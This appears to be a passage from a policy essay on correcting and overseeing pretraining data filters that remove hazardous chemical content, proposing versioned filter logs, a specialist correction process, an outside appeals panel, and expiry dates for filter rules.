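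After a chemical accident, a developer could not retrain a large model in time to help, but it could connect the model within hours to treatment and safety documents collected beforehand. Responders who run an open-weight model offline would need to have downloaded the documents already, and the model would need to be able to use them. Circuit breaking, for example, could stop the model from using them.

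### A correction process for filters

Suppose a poison specialist notices that a model gives poor answers about treating one kind of exposure, and reports it to the developer. A workable process might run as follows:

1. The developer searches its log and finds that version 7 of the filter removed several treatment guides on the subject.
2. Specialists read those guides and a random sample of similar documents that the filter removed.
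3. They find that most are harmless, so the developer changes the rule and tests it as version 8.
4. The developer makes the guides available to the model at run time and adds them to the data for its next training run.
5. It publishes a short description of the change and informs companies that use its filtered dataset or have adapted the model.

Numbering the versions lets the developer work out which models a mistake affected. Each version should have a date, a written definition of what it removes, a record of its settings and a list of the models trained with it. The fifth step is equivalent to telling every holder about a successful challenge, and it would be easiest for developers who know who their customers are.

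The log need not be large. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed about 34.5 million documents from the main dataset. A 200-byte entry for each, recording an identifier, the filter version and the reason for removal, would take up about 7 gigabytes in total. Like any list of flagged documents, the log would be sensitive, so the developer should restrict access and leave out the classifier's scores unless reviewers need them.

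Complaints could reveal the same information. Someone could submit hundreds of papers and learn from the replies which ones the developer thought dangerous. To prevent this, the developer could announce changes by broad subject and never confirm whether it had removed a particular paper. But then the specialist would not know whether to appeal, so an outside panel should see the refusals automatically and review a selection of them.

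Since few people will know enough to complain, developers also have to look for mistakes themselves. They could repeat an auditor's sampling of removed documents whenever the filter changes. If much of the sample in one subject is harmless, changing the rule will help more than restoring documents one at a time.

The outside panel should work in the same way. The classification panel decided only 14 appeals in a year, and a panel that judged individual web pages would fall behind even faster. One ruling that a filter should keep guides to treating poisoning could restore thousands of documents. Anyone should be able to bring a case, because a filter affects people who have no special access to the data. Disputed text should stay out of training until the panel decides, but the developer could supply medical and safety documents at run time while the case is pending. The panel would also need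 a deadline before each major training run, since a later ruling would have to wait for the next model.

Expiry dates would force developers to reconsider rules that nobody has challenged. A rule could expire before each major training run or after two years, whichever came first. Reviewers would check whether the material is still hard to find, whether the filter still detects it and how much harmless text the filter removes. They could then tighten or relax the rule.

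The developer should decide in advance what happens if nobody carries out the review. For doubtful documents on subjects such as industrial safety, the rule could end and the text could return to the training data. The most dangerous material should stay out, and the panel should publicly report that the review is overdue.
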